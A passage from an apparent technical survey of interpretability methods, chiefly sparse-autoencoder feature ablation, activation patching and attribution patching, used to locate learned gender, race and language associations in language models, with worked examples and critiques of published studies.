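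Researchers could test this by giving the model a prompt whose answer depends on the relation, such as "The opposite of hot is". They could then remove the same features and measure the logit difference between "cold" and a rival word.

### Early and late layers

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how removing features at each layer of several models changed the output. The researchers studied features that respond to one word and its variants, because such a feature has a clear correct label. For each feature, they found places in ordinary text where it was active, subtracted it, and recorded the change in the logit of its word. They compared this with the effect of removing control features whose average strength was within a factor of two of the tested feature's.

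Removing a single-word feature lowered the word's logit more than removing a control in 178 of 208 layers, counting each combination of model and SAE type separately. The average drop was larger in the last quarter of the layers than in the first, by a factor of 13 to 30 in Gemma 2 2B, depending on the SAE type, and three to four in Gemma 3 1B. Early removals changed more of what the logit lens showed in later layers than late removals did. Part of this difference may arise because the measure is a total over later layers, and a removal at layer 2 has many more of them to affect than one at layer 24.

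As with amnesic probing, if removing an early feature changes the output only slightly, that is weak evidence that the feature has no role. For example, removing an early feature that identifies the word "nurse" could leave the pronoun unchanged if other parts of the activation also identify the word.

The drop in the word's logit shows that a single-word feature affects this score, but not that the model needs the feature to continue the text correctly. Such a feature is typically active where its word has just appeared, and the model rarely has to predict the same word again at that point. Cho and colleagues also selected features whose directions resemble the word's embedding, so subtracting one can lower the word's logit almost automatically. They compared the selected features with others that resemble an embedding equally closely, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine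 cases.

Removing features for numbers and digits had the largest effect. Removing one lowered the logit of its number by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.06 for ordinary nouns. A researcher looking for a prior over numbers may therefore find single features with a measurable effect, but a feature that represents 30 may not be what makes the model prefer 30.

The result of a removal also depends on the SAE. After each removal, Cho and colleagues used the logit lens at the same layer to check whether the word still ranked about as high as before. In Gemma 3 1B, the word kept about the same rank for 91% of the features from one type of SAE and 68% of those from another. The higher figure suggests that other features can make up for the missing one, while the lower figure suggests more reliance on single features. Since the model is the same, the difference must come from how the SAEs divide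 up its activations. A claim that a feature is necessary is safer if it holds for more than one SAE.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied feature ablation to an association between gender and profession. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies labelled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could succeed by using either gender or profession. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M and tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

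The first step was to find the features that affected the classifier. Running the model again without each feature in turn would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients:

change in output after removal ≈ −(sensitivity × strength)

In the "nurse" example, the logit difference rises by 0.4 for each unit of the "female" feature, which has a strength of 2.0. The estimated change from removing the feature is therefore −0.8, which matches the fall from 3.3 to 2.5. The estimate is exact because the example is linear. In a real network, the sensitivity changes as the feature weakens, so Marks and colleagues combined the sensitivities at ten points between the original strength and zero.

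This produced 67 features across several layers. The researchers read text that activated each one, without using any further labels, and judged that 55 were irrelevant to a person's profession. One of these, for example, promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. They then removed all 55. They call this procedure SHIFT, for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. The table shows how often the classifier's output matched the profession and the gender on the balanced test set, and its lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

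| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly predicted gender. Removing the 55 features reduced its agreement with gender almost to chance (50%) and made it much better at identifying professions. Random damage would not normally improve accuracy, so this is strong evidence that the classifier had relied on these features. Removing the same number of neurons worked less well, even though the researchers used the balanced labels to choose them.

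However, this success does not locate a learned prior in Pythia. Pythia's activations contained information about gender, but the classifier learned to link gender with profession from its training biographies. If the researchers had trained it on biographies of female professors and male nurses, it would have learned the opposite link from the same activations. To test the language model's own association, they would have to remove the features and measure how this changes Pythia's preference between "he" and "she" after a profession is mentioned.

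The features are also only part of the computation. In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Marks and colleagues also traced the features that Gemma 2 2B uses to choose the verb that agrees with a subject. About 500 components accounted for most of the model's performance on this task, but some were SAE remainders. Leaving out the remainders in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

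Several later studies have turned SHIFT into a test of SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human judge with a language model and scored the result as a share of the possible improvement:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

For the profession accuracies in the table, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. The method worked on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. With newer types of SAE, such as TopK, one SAE at one layer was often enough, whereas Marks and colleagues had used SAEs throughout the model. Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether removals were selective by training probes for several related classes and checking whether removing the features for one class left the other probes' accuracy unchanged.

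The outcome depends on what the SAE has learned. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) trained their SAEs further on text similar to the biographies, which raised accuracy on the worst group by 12.5 points compared with general-purpose SAEs. They used balanced labels instead of human judgement to choose the features, so the gain comes from the SAEs having learned better features, not from people judging them better. The automated test has since become part of *SAEBench* (2025), a standard benchmark, and *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it to evaluate combinations of SAEs.

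### Race in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, studied associations the model itself had learned in training. They trained a probe on SAE features to predict whether the patient in a hospital discharge summary was Black or white, using the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive feature was active on phrases such as "African American" and also on references to cocaine, gunshot wounds and imprisonment.

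Ahsan and Wallace asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. Strengthening this feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models' explanations never mentioned race. The feature is therefore enough to raise the predicted risk, at least at strengths that may exceed those in ordinary runs.

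To test removal, the researchers first had the models write 500 short patient descriptions for each condition and counted how many of the patients were Black.

| Condition | Original model | Anti-stereotype instruction | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension (2B) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature worked better than instructing the models to avoid stereotypes. But race was the output in this task, and the feature represents race, so removing it may simply make the models less likely to write "Black" or "African American", whatever the condition. Repeating the test with a condition that the models do not associate with race would show whether removal weakens the association or only makes those words less likely. Ahsan and Wallace also rebuilt the activations from the SAE's features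 after the removal. If they did not add back the part of the activations that the SAE doesn't capture, some of the change may come from the reconstruction. They could test this by rebuilding the activations without removing any features.

In a second group of tasks, the input stated the patient's race. The models judged from a patient's notes whether the patient was at risk of a condition, or decided from a case description whether to give pain medication. Each case had two versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. The logit difference between "yes" and "no" changed by between 0.15 and 0.51 with race in all five combinations of task and model. The change did not always go against Black patients; the smaller model, for example, was more likely to give them pain medication.

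Ahsan and Wallace removed every feature they had identified as related to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The logit difference between "yes" and "no" changed by only 0.01% to 2.9%. That figure understates the effect on bias because it measures the change against the whole preference for an answer instead of the gap between the two versions. But the gap hardly changed either. It shrank by 0.05 out of 0.51 for uterine fibroids and by 0.03 out of 0.18 for gestational hypertension, and stayed the same in the other three cases. Removing race features from five layers at once did not help. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five cases, though for cocaine abuse it made the models lean towards "yes" for white patients.

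The models used race even in cases where removing the race features had no effect, because the two versions of each case differed only in race and the models' preferences differed. Most of race's effect on the answer therefore did not pass through the removed features. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes the models represent race in a more dispersed form, entangled with clinical concepts. If so, removing the rest of it could also remove medical information that the models need. The missing part could also be in the SAE's remainder, or attention may have carried it to other tokens before the layer where the features were removed. Copying the whole activation from one version of a case into the other would include anything in the remainder, because it does not depend on which features the SAE has learned.

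## Activation patching: moving an association from one prompt to another

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run. For example, researchers can copy the activation at "nurse" into a run on a sentence about a mechanic and see whether the model now prefers "she".

### The procedure

A basic experiment needs three runs of the model, as Zhang and Nanda describe in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023):

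1. Write two prompts that have the same number of tokens and differ only in the cue, such as "The nurse went home because" and "The mechanic went home because".
2. Run the model on the first prompt and store its activations. This is the source run.
3. Run the model on the second prompt and record the logit difference between "she" and "he". This is the target run.
4. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the stored one. The later layers continue from the altered activation.
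5. Repeat the fourth step for other layers and positions.

The recovery score is the share of the gap between target and source behaviour that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched − target) / (source − target)

If the logit difference is 3 in the source run, −1 in the target run and 1 in the patched run, the recovery score is (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2/4 = 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model behaves as it did in the source run. Scores can be negative or exceed 1. If the two prompts produce almost the same logit difference, the denominator is close to zero and the score becomes unstable, so the model needs to behave clearly differently on the two prompts.

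Researchers can copy the whole residual stream at a position or only the output of one component, such as a feed-forward layer or an attention head. Copying the residual stream replaces everything earlier layers have written there, while copying one component's output replaces only that component's contribution. Copying a single output usually has a smaller effect, but it lets researchers locate the source of that effect more precisely.

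### What the two prompts hold constant

A patch can reveal only what differs between the two runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while copying them from the Italian version shows where it handles the language. Neither patch reveals components that behave the same way in both runs, such as one that recognises a statement about a location.

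This makes some learned priors hard to find by patching. If a component adds 0.7 to the score of the answer 30 on every counting prompt, its output is the same in both runs, and copying it from one to the other changes nothing. Learned associations are easier to find because researchers can swap the cue. For a prior without a cue, they need two prompts that differ in how much the model relies on the prior. They could, for example, use the counting prompt with and without "do not rely on your prior knowledge", the sentence that raised Llama 3's accuracy.

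Some earlier studies created the target run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words instead of replacing the words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. When they patched the feed-forward layers, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while replacing words produced a much weaker one. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. They found tentative evidence that noise disrupts the network's normal mechanisms, and they recommend replacing words.

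### Inserting a behaviour and disrupting it

Patching an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. They call the reverse noising, which tests whether the replaced activation is necessary for the behaviour, and stress that the two methods can give different results.

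Suppose components A and B both respond to "nurse", and a later component raises the score of "she" depending on their outputs. Either output might be enough for the later component to do this, or it might need both. The table shows what happens when researchers patch A alone.

| How A and B combine | Inserting A into the "mechanic" run | Disrupting A in the "nurse" run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | The model prefers "she" | Nothing changes, because B still works |
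| Both are required | Nothing changes, because B is missing | The preference for "she" disappears |

A researcher who disrupts components one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither A nor B matters if the two are redundant. Inserting them one at a time leads to the same mistake if both are required. Patching A and B together gives the right answer in both cases, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of components.

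Redundancy occurs in real models. In one common test, the model reads "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and has to answer "Mary". When researchers disable an attention head that normally copies the correct name, other heads that previously had little effect partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which they restored about 70% of the lost effect, so a head that normally adds 1 to the logit difference would appear to add only 0.3.

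Insertion also tends to pick out later components. In an invented example by Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Inserting only the neuron's output into a run on random words restores "Prize", because that output already reflects both words from the source run. Inserting only the head's output does not restore it. Disrupting the head, the neuron or either word shows that all are necessary.

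Copying the activation at "nurse" into the "mechanic" run inserts a preference for "she" but also removes whatever had favoured "he", and the logit difference cannot separate these effects. Patching into a profession that the model associates about equally with men and women would make it easier to see whether the "nurse" activation favours "she" by itself.

### Logit difference, probability and KL divergence

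The choice of measure can change which components seem important. Suppose "she" and "he" are the only possible answers and a component adds 2 to the logit difference. If the difference was −1 before, the probability of "she" rises from 27% to 73%. If it was 3 before, the probability rises from 95% to 99%. The component changes the logit difference equally in both cases, but its effect on the probability is more than ten times as large in the first.

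Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer, since a probability close to zero cannot fall much further. In the task with John and Mary, GPT-2 small has two known attention heads that lower the score of the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time, using prompts with replaced words, they detected both heads with logit difference but only one with probability.

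The main weakness of the logit difference is that it can improve when a patch damages the model. If a patch makes both answers equally likely, the logit difference in the example above rises from −1 to 0, giving a recovery score of 0.25 even though the patch transferred no information about "nurse". Researchers should therefore check each answer's logit separately.

KL divergence, which the tuned lens study used to compare predictions, takes every token into account:

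KL = sum over all tokens of P_source × log(P_source / P_patched)

A successful patch lowers the divergence from the source run. This measure penalises a patch that makes the model produce an arbitrary word, but it also registers changes unrelated to the association. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, and they trust logit difference the most when the measures disagree.

### A map over layers and positions

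Repeating the patch at every layer and position produces a map of recovery scores. If the prompts differ only in the profession, two of these scores are always 1. Copying the profession's embedding before the first layer turns the target prompt into the source prompt, and copying the vector at the last position after the final layer transfers the vector from which the model computes its answer. The position where patching recovers the answer must therefore move from the profession to the last token across the layers, and the map shows at which layers this happens.

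In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) measured this shift in OLMo 2 13B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. Their source prompt was "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the models should complete with "linguist". The target prompt replaced "linguist" with "actor". In the early layers, only patches at the changed word had much effect, while in the late layers the effective patches were at the final token. They describe this result as consistent with earlier work.

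Patching the last token fails in early layers because later attention can still read "actor" from its original position. The patch starts to work once later layers no longer depend on that position. The layer where recovery rises therefore shows roughly when the information has finished reaching the last token, but the model may have computed it much earlier at another position.

The map does not show in what form the association moves. The model could compute that a nurse is probably female at the word "nurse" and send that to the last token. Or it could send the word itself and convert it into a preference for "she" at the end. A copy of the whole residual stream contains both the profession and the gender, so it would have the same effect either way. The copied difference can be regular enough to compute from a formula. Zhang and McCoy used one that combines each word with its grammatical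 role, and the resulting patches reproduced the map almost exactly, with correlations above 0.999 in all three models.

Researchers can find out what a patch transfers by copying only part of the activation or by comparing different source runs. Two studies of learned priors used these methods.

### A direction that chooses between prompt and prior knowledge

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the part of a model that controls whether it follows the prompt or its prior knowledge. A typical prompt contained the statement "The capital of France is London", a question asking for the capital of France, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. The correct answer was "Paris" under the first instruction and "London" under the second. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on such prompts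 and counted a question as correct only if the model answered correctly under both instructions.

Minder and colleagues first copied attention outputs at the last token between prompts that differed only in the instruction. Copying the outputs from layers 12 to 16 switched the answer from "London" to "Paris", or the reverse. These layers could have carried either the answer or the decision about which answer to give. To find out which, the researchers used a readout that estimates which words an intermediate activation represents. In this readout, "London" remained improbable until after layer 24, so layers 12 to 16 probably carried the decision.

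Minder and colleagues then patched between prompts with the same instruction but different answers. The answer from prior knowledge depended on layers 13 to 18 as well as layer 24, while the answer from the prompt mostly arrived after layer 24. Neither answer transferred well without layer 24. They suggest that this layer reads the decision and loads the matching answer.

Next, they looked for a single direction u that carries the decision at layer 16. Instead of copying the whole residual stream, they replaced only the target activation's component along u:

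h′ = h_target − (u · h_target) u + (u · h_source) u

They trained u, which has length 1, so that this replacement would make the model give the source run's answer, while keeping the model's weights fixed. Finally, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the component to 6 to make the model follow the prompt, or to −6 to make it use prior knowledge. The model answered 83% of questions correctly under both settings, compared with 95% with the written instruction.

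This result alone shows only that some direction at layer 16 can change the answer, because training selected u for that purpose. Two other findings make it more likely that models normally use this direction. First, it also worked in the instruction-tuned Llama model before fine-tuning, which reached 73% with it, far more than with a written instruction. Second, when Minder and colleagues ran different versions of the model on ordinary prompts without patching, the versions that followed the instruction better also had a wider gap along u between the two instructions (correlation 0.908).

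On the base model, which had not learned to follow instructions, the direction scored 0% without examples but worked well when the prompt included ten. It had relatively little effect on a base model fine-tuned for the task. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Control was generally better when the model could copy the answer from the prompt than when it had to reason from a false statement.

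The study locates a switch that controls whether the model answers from prior knowledge, and locates the knowledge itself less precisely. The switch applies when the prompt conflicts with what the model has learned, which may be why steering along a direction of this kind lowered Llama 3's accuracy at counting and acronyms.

### Where a model settles its output language

*Language Defaults Before Content* used different source runs to separate the language of an answer from its content. From a set of sentences available in many languages, the researchers chose ones that a model translated well in one direction but poorly in another. Each prompt contained five examples and ended with the name of the output language and a colon. The researchers copied the residual stream at this last token from the successful translation (the source run) into the unsuccessful one (the target run), one layer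 at a time.

They compared four interventions:

- Matched: the activation from the successful translation of the same sentence.
- Shuffled: the activation from the successful translation of a different sentence.
- Mean: the average activation over all successful translations.
- Mean difference: the average for successful translations minus the average for unsuccessful ones, added to the target activation instead of replacing it.

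Only the matched source contains information about the particular sentence. If all four sources have the same effect, the patch transfers something the successful runs share, such as the output language. If the matched source works better, the patch also transfers content.

In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, the first large effect was a switch to English. In six pairs of translation directions, the source prompts asked for English and the target prompts for another language. Each patched output was compared with a correct English translation using chrF++, a score based on matching words and character sequences. Patching from a matched source raised the score by 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 at layer 16, while a shuffled source raised it by 7.8 and 28.5. The mean and the mean difference also worked, so using the same direction for every sentence was enough to change the language.

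Content began to transfer one layer later. The researchers measured this with seven pairs in which both prompts asked for the same language. At layer 17, the matched source improved the translation by 1.79 points and the shuffled source made it worse by 2.35. The gap between them was 0.43 points at layer 16. The researchers found the same change in a multiple-choice reading test, using questions that the model answered correctly in one language but incorrectly in another. Accuracy with a matched source rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with a shuffled source stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

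Other output languages mostly took effect later, around layers 22 to 24, and the patch rarely produced them when the two languages were similar. It changed 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese but at most 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish. The order of the three stages was the same in two other models:

| Model | Switch to English | Content | Choice between related languages |
|---|---|---|---|
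| Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (32 layers) | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The first two stages are less clearly separate in Llama, because the switch to English built up gradually from layer 10 to 13 and the matched source already had a small advantage at layer 13.

The researchers interpret the first stage as a default to English, which would be a learned prior. The patches are only indirect evidence for this, because the source prompts asked for English and included English examples, so the copied activation may have encoded that request. The difference in timing does suggest that models treat English differently from most other languages, although pairs with other common European languages also switched early. A more direct test would use source prompts that do not specify a language. If patching in their activations also switched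 the output to English at layer 16, the signal would be a default.

The same study used SAEs to look for features behind the switch. The directions of 50 features could rebuild 80% of the average difference between source and target activations at layer 13 and 76% at layer 17, but only 48% at layer 15 and 54% at layer 16, where the switch takes effect. The study also removed features for the original language, added features for English, or did both. The share of outputs in English stayed between 0% and 5% with these edits, compared with 76% to 97% when whole activations were patched.

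A search based only on SAE features would have missed this switch, even though the SAEs reconstructed the activations fairly accurately. The researchers got the same negative result with up to 100 features and at four times the strength. They acknowledge that the failure may still be due to the dictionary or the choice of features. In Llama, the reconstructions were too poor to run the test.

For related languages, by contrast, 50 features at layers 24 and 25 could rebuild more than 90% of the activation difference between, for example, Swedish and Nynorsk. But adding or removing these features did not change the output language, and even copying the whole activation changed it in only 6% to 7% of cases. The output language may depend on earlier tokens, which a patch at the last token does not alter.

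A final experiment supports the distinction between language and content. In each source activation, the researchers kept only the features that were active in at least 90% of the sentences, removing those specific to a few. Compared with copying the full activation, this improved the English output by 4.6 points at layer 16 but worsened it by 3.6 points at layer 17. Removing random features instead gave worse output at both layers, so the result depends on which features are removed.

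### Gender and race in clinical prompts

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used patching to look for the gender and race that a model assigns to patients. They asked OLMo 7B Instruct to write short descriptions of patients with particular conditions. The patient was a woman in 98% of the descriptions for sarcoidosis and 94% of those for multiple sclerosis. In US studies, women make up about 64% and 76% of patients with these conditions.

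The source prompt was simply "The patient is Male". Ahsan and colleagues copied the feed-forward output at "Male" to each token of the target prompt, at the same layer. They measured how much of the possible increase in the probability of "Male" the patch achieved:

rewrite score = (probability after patching − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.55, for example, the score is 0.5. The average score over six conditions that the model associates with women was highest at layer 18, at the last token of the condition's name. For rheumatoid arthritis and sarcoidosis, patching at an earlier token gave a higher score, perhaps because the model had identified the condition before the end of its name.

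Copying layer 18's output changed the patients' gender in the generated descriptions only when Ahsan and colleagues multiplied it by at least 2. The model then described all the patients with sarcoidosis or multiple sclerosis as men. The quality of the text hardly changed, so the scaled patch did not simply damage the model. But the need for scaling shows that the layer's normal output was too weak to outweigh other signs that the patient was female, which may come from other layers or tokens.

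They also took the source activation from a prompt about prostate cancer that did not specify the patient's gender. The scaled patch again changed every patient's gender. To change patients from male to female, they copied an activation for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, into prompts about colon cancer. This raised the share of female patients from 8% to 96% without any scaling. The model therefore derives a gender from the name of a condition and represents it in a form that affects the answer.

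The activation for prostate cancer also affected sentences about professions. Ahsan and colleagues chose sentences such as "The nurse was fired because" that the model continued with a female pronoun. When they multiplied the activation by 5 and patched it in, the pronoun changed in 25 of 26 test sentences. This suggests that the model uses a shared representation of gender for medical conditions and professions, although a patch this strong might change the pronoun through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

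Prostate cancer and preeclampsia determine a patient's sex by definition, so these experiments do not directly test a statistical association. A more direct test would copy the activation for multiple sclerosis into a prompt about colon cancer. If that also made the patients in the model's output female, the activation would carry the learned association between multiple sclerosis and women.

Race was harder to locate than gender. The model described 69% of sarcoidosis patients as Black and 74% of hepatitis B patients as Asian. Patches affected the patient's race in the output at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20, and at more than one token. Patching a single layer had less effect than it had for gender, even with scaling. Patching each layer together with the five layers on either side worked best. This fits what Ahsan and Wallace later found, that removing race features from Gemma 2 barely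 changed its clinical judgements.

Ahsan and colleagues then tested whether inserting a gender or race changes a clinical judgement. They took 1,000 hospital notes about women with anxiety, removed the gendered words, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. This time, they copied the residual stream to the last token, at layer 18 for gender and layer 20 for race, and doubled it. The model classified patients as at risk 3.5 percentage points more often when the patch marked them as female rather than male, and 8.25 points more often when it marked them as Black rather than white.

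Stating the patient's gender in the prompt gave a difference of 3.6 points, and stating race gave a difference of 4.3. Inserting race by patching had about twice the effect of stating it, possibly because of the scaling. The results varied considerably with the wording of the question, and all come from one model.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Patching every layer and position of a 14-token prompt in a 32-layer model takes 448 runs for each pair of prompts. Testing individual attention heads or neurons takes many more. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once, using the gradient method that Marks and colleagues applied to removing features. A single backward pass through the network computes every gradient, and the estimate for one activation is:

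estimated effect = gradient · (source activation − target activation)

The estimate is inaccurate when the sensitivity changes between the target and source activations. For example, suppose an activation is a single number a, which is 0 in the target run and 2 in the source run, and the logit difference is 2a − 0.5a². At a = 0, the sensitivity is 2, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 2 × 2 = 4. The true effect is 4 − 2 = 2.

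Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the change, rather than to the patched component itself. Earlier corrections relied on the curvature of the component, meaning how quickly its own sensitivity changes. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it. Zhang and Wang therefore add a second term:

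corrected effect = estimated effect + ½ × network curvature × (source activation − target activation)²

In the example, the curvature is −1, so the corrected estimate is 4 − ½ × 1 × 4 = 2, which is exact. For activations with many numbers, the curvature is a matrix, but computing the correction takes only one more backward pass. The correction can overshoot when the two activations differ greatly. Dividing the change into several smaller steps helps.

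The correction also indicates which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang score each estimate by dividing the size of the second term by the size of the original estimate, which gives 2/4 = 0.5 in the example. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

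The table shows the error, as a percentage of the range of effects, for the five components with the largest true effects in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Choosing a larger number | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction hardly helped with factual recall, the task most similar to retrieving a learned association. The researchers created the target prompts for this task by inserting random words, which may cause unusually large changes in the activations. This cannot fully explain the poor result, because they also inserted random words for the number task, where the correction worked well.

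Such errors can cause researchers to miss an important component. In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest effect in exact patching, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. Without the correction, a researcher who tested only the top 20 components would have missed this head.

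A follow-up by Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, uses exact patches to learn the errors in the estimates. In a demonstration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and their errors were similar from prompt to prompt. Exact measurements of each component on some prompts can therefore correct the estimate of its average effect on others. For factual completion in two Qwen models, this reduced the error in the estimated average effects by 75% to 79%. This method seems better than the curvature correction for studying an association over many prompts, if they all come from the same task. For a single prompt, it is safer to choose candidates with attribution patching and then patch those exactly.

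## What a successful or failed patch does not show

Even an exact patch with a recovery score of 1 shows only that the inserted activation is sufficient to produce the answer. In an ordinary run, the model may reach the same answer by another route. A patch that changes nothing is only weak evidence that the model does not use an association, because the patch may have failed to move it.

### A full activation carries more than the association

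The activation at "nurse" encodes the profession, its usual workplace, the fact that the word is singular, and anything else that earlier layers have added. Copying it into the "mechanic" run transfers all of this, and any part of it could be raising the score of "she".

In the three-number example from the earlier sections, the activation is (0.5, 2.0, −1.0) at "nurse" and (0.6, −1.0, 0.5) at "mechanic". The later layers compute the logit difference between "she" and "he" as (−5, 0.4, −5) · h, which is 3.3 for the nurse and −5.9 for the mechanic. Copying the whole activation from "nurse" to "mechanic" gives a recovery score of 1. Copying only the middle number, which represents gender, raises the logit difference from −5.9 to −4.7, a recovery score of 1.2/9.2 = 0.13, so most of the effect comes from information about the workplace.

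The problem grows with the number of differences between the prompts. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) studied how models respond to wording that women use more often than men, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "our" and "lovely". They had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, once with more of these features and once with fewer. For emails and job applications, the four models they tested mostly gave plainer answers to the version with more of them.

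They patched activations between the two versions in Llama 3.2 3B to find the layers responsible. One pair of requests was "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team" and "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal with our team". These differ in length and directness, and only the second proposes working together, so a patch between them carries all three differences.

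Such a patch cannot show that the model associates the wording with women. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use it as a proxy for gender, partly because probes for the wording and for the gender of a sign-off name both did best at layer 5. But they describe the two representations as largely separate within that layer. Asking the model to sign off with a man's or a woman's name had no significant effect on the answers, although a probe could read the name's gender with 72% accuracy. The model may simply be responding to hedges and the word "together".

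### The fixed ends of the layer map

As the map for a single changed word showed, the structure of a transformer determines some patching results in advance. If two prompts have the same length and a researcher reads the prediction at the last token, the recovery scores at the two ends of the network depend only on which positions the researcher patches:

| Positions patched | Before the first layer | After the final layer |
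|---|---|---|
| All positions | 1 | 1 |
| Only an earlier word, the one difference between the prompts | 1 | 0 |
| Only the last token, if it is the same in both prompts | 0 | 1 |

Copying the activations at every position also gives a score of 1 at the layers in between. Each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's activations, so the rest of the run is identical to the source run.

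An untrained network would give these same scores, as long as its outputs for the two prompts differed. Only scores from the layers in between can be evidence of what the model has learned.

In the study of gender-associated wording, patching the early layers had the strongest effect. The KL divergence between the target run's output before and after the patch averaged 6.57 at the first of 28 layers (layer 0), 5.89 at layer 15 and 5.44 at layer 22. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the early layers contribute most to the effect of wording, and that this supports the probe results. But early patches have a large effect whenever they cover the words that differ, whatever the model does with those words later.

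Van Koevering and Field do not report which positions they patched. If the prompts were the same length, patching every position would produce the same divergence at every layer, while patching only the last token would usually produce a divergence that rises towards the final layer. Their results fit neither pattern. The two versions of a request also often differ in length, so their positions do not correspond. If they matched tokens by position number, an activation from "email" could have replaced one from "maybe".

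Their measure cannot rule out this kind of damage, because it records how far a patch moves the output from the target run's original output, but not whether it moves the output towards the source run's. Suppose the target run gives three answers probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, and the source run gives them 5%, 90% and 5%. A patch that reproduces the source run's probabilities has the same divergence from the target run as one that gives 5%, 5% and 90%, making the irrelevant third answer the most likely. Measuring the divergence from the source run as well would distinguish the two cases.

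### Swapping the meanings of a word

The ends of the map also explain most of a result about ambiguous words. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) copied the residual stream at "bank" from one sentence into another, using pairs such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". They then counted how many of the patched run's ten most probable next tokens matched those of the source run. The table shows the average match for words with unrelated meanings, with the range covering both directions of the swap.

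| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

The vectors for the two meanings were furthest apart in the middle layers and closer together in the late ones. In GPT-2 Small, for example, their average cosine distance was 0.07 in the early layers, 0.22 in the middle layers and 0.17 in the late layers. Scott and colleagues conclude from the patches that the late vectors still determine the output, even though they are closer together.

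That conclusion is true, but it did not need an experiment. The experiment must have measured the prediction at the ambiguous word itself, because a swap in the last few layers could hardly have changed the prediction at a later token. A swap in those layers therefore replaces almost the same vector from which the model computes its output. The match would approach 100% for any two sentences, even ones without an ambiguous word.

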